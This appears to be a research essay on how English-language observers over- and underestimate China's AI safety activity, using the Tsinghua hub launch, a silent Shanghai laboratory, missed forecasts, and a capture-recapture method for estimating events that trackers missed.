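
A couple of days before WAIC in July 2026, Tsinghua University's College of AI launched an AI safety hub, and Nathan Labenz flew to Beijing for the launch. According to Cognitive Revolution, the speakers said they wanted to model it on Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where safety researchers work side by side. They counted about 16 such hubs worldwide. They planned to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers, and the founding board included a European professor who was moving to Beijing.

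Tsinghua published an announcement of the launch ceremony in Chinese, but the podcast's producers searched in English and Chinese and found no other coverage. People who write in English either had not noticed the event or had not thought it worth covering, which made China look less active. The search may have missed something behind a paywall, and a launch ceremony is weak evidence of the research that will follow.

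Some other openings did get English notices. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announced one in March, and Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025) announced another the previous September. Both notices are on local government websites. Whether an opening is announced in English may depend more on who runs an English website than on how relevant the new institution is to frontier AI risk.

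City departments established the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July 2024, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. It was a partnership between the Governance Research Center of Shanghai AI Lab and the city's centre for testing and certifying information security. The laboratory had English coverage at the start, but early in 2025 Concordia AI wrote that there had been no news of its activity since.

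There still seems to be none. Three Chinese accounts from 2026 would have been natural places to mention a prominent safety laboratory in Shanghai:

- In July 看看新闻Knews' *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026) ran through the city's main achievements in AI governance, including several international centres and an advice office for companies.
- In September Zhao Caijing (2026), in *以高水平安全治理建设人工智能发展和治理创新高地*, recommended using Shanghai's existing platforms to demonstrate good safety governance. Zhao, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, named an AI incubator and the same advice office.
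- The same month the certification centre, one of the laboratory's two founders, launched a public platform for testing generative AI. It checks models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, among other things. The notice, 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), credits two city departments with guiding the work.

None of the three accounts mentions the laboratory. It may have closed, or never really started, or its staff may be working under the founders' names. The omission doesn't establish which, since none of the writers set out to list every institution in the city. Concordia's newsletter also printed the laboratory's name only in English, so anyone relying on it to search in Chinese has to guess the original.

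The Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance is easier to trace than the Shanghai laboratory. It opened on 3 September 2024, and a month later it appeared among the institutions behind a paper on defending models against jailbreaks. The Shanghai laboratory either did nothing comparable or did it without using its name, so observers have no record to follow. Counting it today as a working institution probably makes Shanghai look more active than it is. But both of the laboratory's founders are still at work, so its silence doesn't show that the city has lost interest.

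### Forecasts that someone can check

Concordia makes more checkable statements than most observers, so more of its misses are visible.

In autumn 2024, after the American national security adviser Jake Sullivan had visited Beijing, Concordia told its readers that the two governments had indicated that a second round of official talks on AI was likely. A year later, the talks still hadn't taken place. AI Safety in China also reported that the Chinese readout had promised them only "at an appropriate time". Concordia had interpreted a phrase without a date as a sign that talks were likely, and the error made China look more active in diplomacy. The absence of a second round is poor evidence that Beijing had lost interest, because the United States changed presidents in the meantime. The two countries also agreed that November to maintain human control over nuclear weapons, which is more than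 a second meeting might have produced.

Early in 2025 Concordia wrote, correctly, that China had not set up a national AI safety institute. CnAISDA launched within weeks, and anyone who kept citing the sentence after that made China look less active than it was. MERICS's *Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* had described experts speculating about whether Beijing would pick one institution or create a network. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* held up better because it examined which institutions already did the work.

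Some forecasts are so vague that they can hardly be proved wrong. Concordia also wrote that the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight "will certainly be implemented". An optimist can point to TC260's frameworks as implementation, and a sceptic can answer that companies don't have to follow them. If the forecast had named a date and a minimum, such as one compulsory test, people could now check whether it came true.

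Several other claims have turned out to be wrong or misleading.

| Claim | What the record shows | Step that failed | How China looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023: none of ten experts in a DigiChina forum explicitly raised a major overhaul of the draft rules on generative AI | CAC had loosened them considerably by July | Interpretation | More active |
| Early 2025: Concordia AI suggested that interest in safety research might have levelled off | Monthly output was about twice the 2024 average by June | Interpretation | Less active |
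| 2026: an editor's note in China Daily attributed a TC260 framework to the Chinese government | A standards committee issued it, and it is voluntary | Interpretation | More active |
| 2026: SecurityLab claimed in a headline that China had thrown out safety rules | The study counted published test results | Repetition | Less active |
| 2026: Thorbecke wrote that a safety report accompanied 3.6% of Chinese model releases | Only 1.1% had any results by launch | Repetition | More active |

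SecurityLab and Thorbecke distorted the same study in opposite directions. Readers can also misinterpret a correct number. For example, Concordia's list of research groups got shorter because Concordia had raised its standard for inclusion.

### Why the errors don't all run one way

Observers usually underestimate how active China is when they miss something, and overestimate it when they take an announcement or a draft at face value. Both mistakes are common because institutions choose what to publicise. A city holds a ceremony when a laboratory opens, but no one publicises the end of a benchmark. Developers' private work leaves no public trace, and if companies that test seldom publish, a lack of publications is weak evidence that a company does no testing. Outsiders are therefore likely to overestimate how many Chinese safety institutions are active and to underestimate how much unpublished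 work companies do, possibly both at the same time.

An observer's purpose also affects what they look for. People who want the United States and China to cooperate look for encouraging signs, while people who study threats look for alarming ones. The Chinese record contains plenty of both, so Labenz in his podcast and Remler in his threat assessment could reach very different results without inventing anything.

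These preferences matter most when events are ambiguous. In the summer of 2026 the press reported that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models. A contributor to DigiChina's forum found it unclear whether the motive was worry about alignment or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how. Someone hoping for cooperation will be tempted to favor the first explanation, and a threat analyst the second.

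Western governments have made errors in both directions outside AI as well. Besides the exaggerated reaction to "common prosperity", Messingschlager mentions that they underestimated the scale of internment in Xinjiang and were slow to grasp China's push to make its own semiconductors, although there were signs of both in Chinese sources. He partly blames ministries that want quick answers and don't reward dissent. He also notes that critical scholars often lose access to Chinese field sites and that MERICS has faced Chinese sanctions. The foreigners who can still visit may therefore be somewhat less critical, on average, than those who can't.

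One bias affects foreign researchers whatever they think of the Chinese government. In the Duke University interview *Iza Ding, Assistant Professor of Political Science, University of Pittsburgh*, Ding (not Jeffrey Ding) warned that people who study China from abroad may take their questions from the latest literature and from news that is already prominent internationally. They could therefore miss a benchmark that quietly stopped in 2024, because it appears in neither.

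### How few people write the English record

A reading list on China and AI, last updated in June 2025, shows how small the circle is. One of its four compilers, Gabriel Wagner, is now a co-author of Concordia's 2026 report, according to the show notes of Cognitive Revolution. The compilers thanked three people for comments on earlier drafts, and all three have work on the list:

- Jeffrey Ding writes ChinAI.
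- Oliver Guest co-wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, and was part of the team of Singer and colleagues that studied CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment.
- Jason Zhou co-wrote Concordia's 2024 report.

Few people can read Chinese policy documents and also understand AI, so it was reasonable for the compilers to seek their comments. The compilers thanked them openly, and warned readers without Chinese or experience of the country against forming strong views from a few sources. But a reader who finds that all the sources on the list agree may be hearing from the same few people several times.

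These observers also read one another, as they should. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* drew on Concordia's work, and Ding used an old issue of Concordia's newsletter for background on CAICT when he checked the three benchmarks. He also cited the judgement in Guest's paper that CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab were among the "most promising" counterparts to foreign safety institutes. Ding's post was then added to the reading list that he and Guest had commented on. Someone who used the June 2025 version of the list a year later would have found his claim that CAICT's tests were narrowing, but not the correction.

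Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose three English-language sources report that the Shanghai laboratory has gone quiet. If each searched Chinese websites, the reader has the results of three searches. If one of the three is Concordia and the other two repeated its report, the reader has the results of one search, and all three sources miss whatever Concordia missed. The quickest way to find out is to see which Chinese document each source cites. Two writers who know each other well can still provide independent evidence if one read a standard and the other interviewed an engineer.

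### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works on lists of events.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tracker lists 40 Chinese AI safety events in a year and another lists 30, and that 20 events are on both lists. The second tracker found 20 of the first one's 40, which is half. If it found half of all the events there were, then its 30 are half of the total:

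40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different events between them, because 40 plus 30 counts the shared 20 twice. So both trackers missed about 10.

This works only if the trackers search independently. Suppose the second one found just 20 events by itself, of which 10 were also on the first list, and then copied another 10 from the first list. It would still show 30 events, with 20 in common, and the formula would still give 60. But the copied events say nothing about how good the second tracker is at finding things. Without them, the calculation is:

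40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

The lists still contain 50 different events, so both trackers missed about 30, three times as many as before.

Shared tastes, like copying, make the overlap between two trackers too large and the estimate too low. Any tracker will find a speech by Xi, but hardly any will find a notice from a city in Hunan. If one tracker specialises in laws and the other in technical papers, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate also leaves out events that neither tracker could find, such as a test inside a company. If the people running the trackers read each other's work and like the same subjects, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

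Nobody seems to have tried this on the real trackers. Concordia's newsletter and the Safe AI Forum's fortnightly briefing would be good candidates. Someone would first have to decide what counts as one event, then find each tracker's source for it.

### What careful researchers do

Much of the published advice on studying China is about avoiding errors like these. Volunteers interviewed 15 academics, most of them at European universities, and several warned against treating the country as a single actor. "CAICT tested 15 coding models" is better than "China tests its models", because a reader can check it and won't assume that CAC or the Politburo was involved. Some also thought that researchers too rarely compare China with other countries. The lapse of two Chinese benchmarks within months means less if American academics drop theirs just as fast, which is easy to look up.

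Observers are also advised to visit China. CSIS's *Doing Fieldwork in China* argues that nobody would accept someone who rarely visited the United States as an expert on America, and that China should be no different. Iza Ding adds that researchers in the country can see whether ideas they formed abroad are plausible, and that Chinese academics are generally happy to work with foreign ones. News of the Tsinghua launch reached English readers through a visitor, which supports this advice. But fieldwork has become riskier. *Researching China in Hard Times* warns that new security rules could expose researchers to heavy penalties merely for collecting or sending data, and that people in the field no longer know where the limits are.

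Messingschlager recommends that government analysts meet privately with outside experts every quarter to have their assumptions challenged. This field is small, so the most useful critic would be someone outside it, perhaps a Chinese sociologist or a lawyer who has never read Concordia's newsletter.

The easiest check is to look again later. Ding ended his 2025 post with a reminder to himself to return "months and years after the initial hullabaloo". It helps to set the date in advance and write down what one expects to find. Someone who recorded the opening of the Shanghai laboratory in July 2024 could have planned to look a year later for a paper, a job advertisement or the name of a director. If they found none of these, they could have changed the entry from "active" to "unknown".
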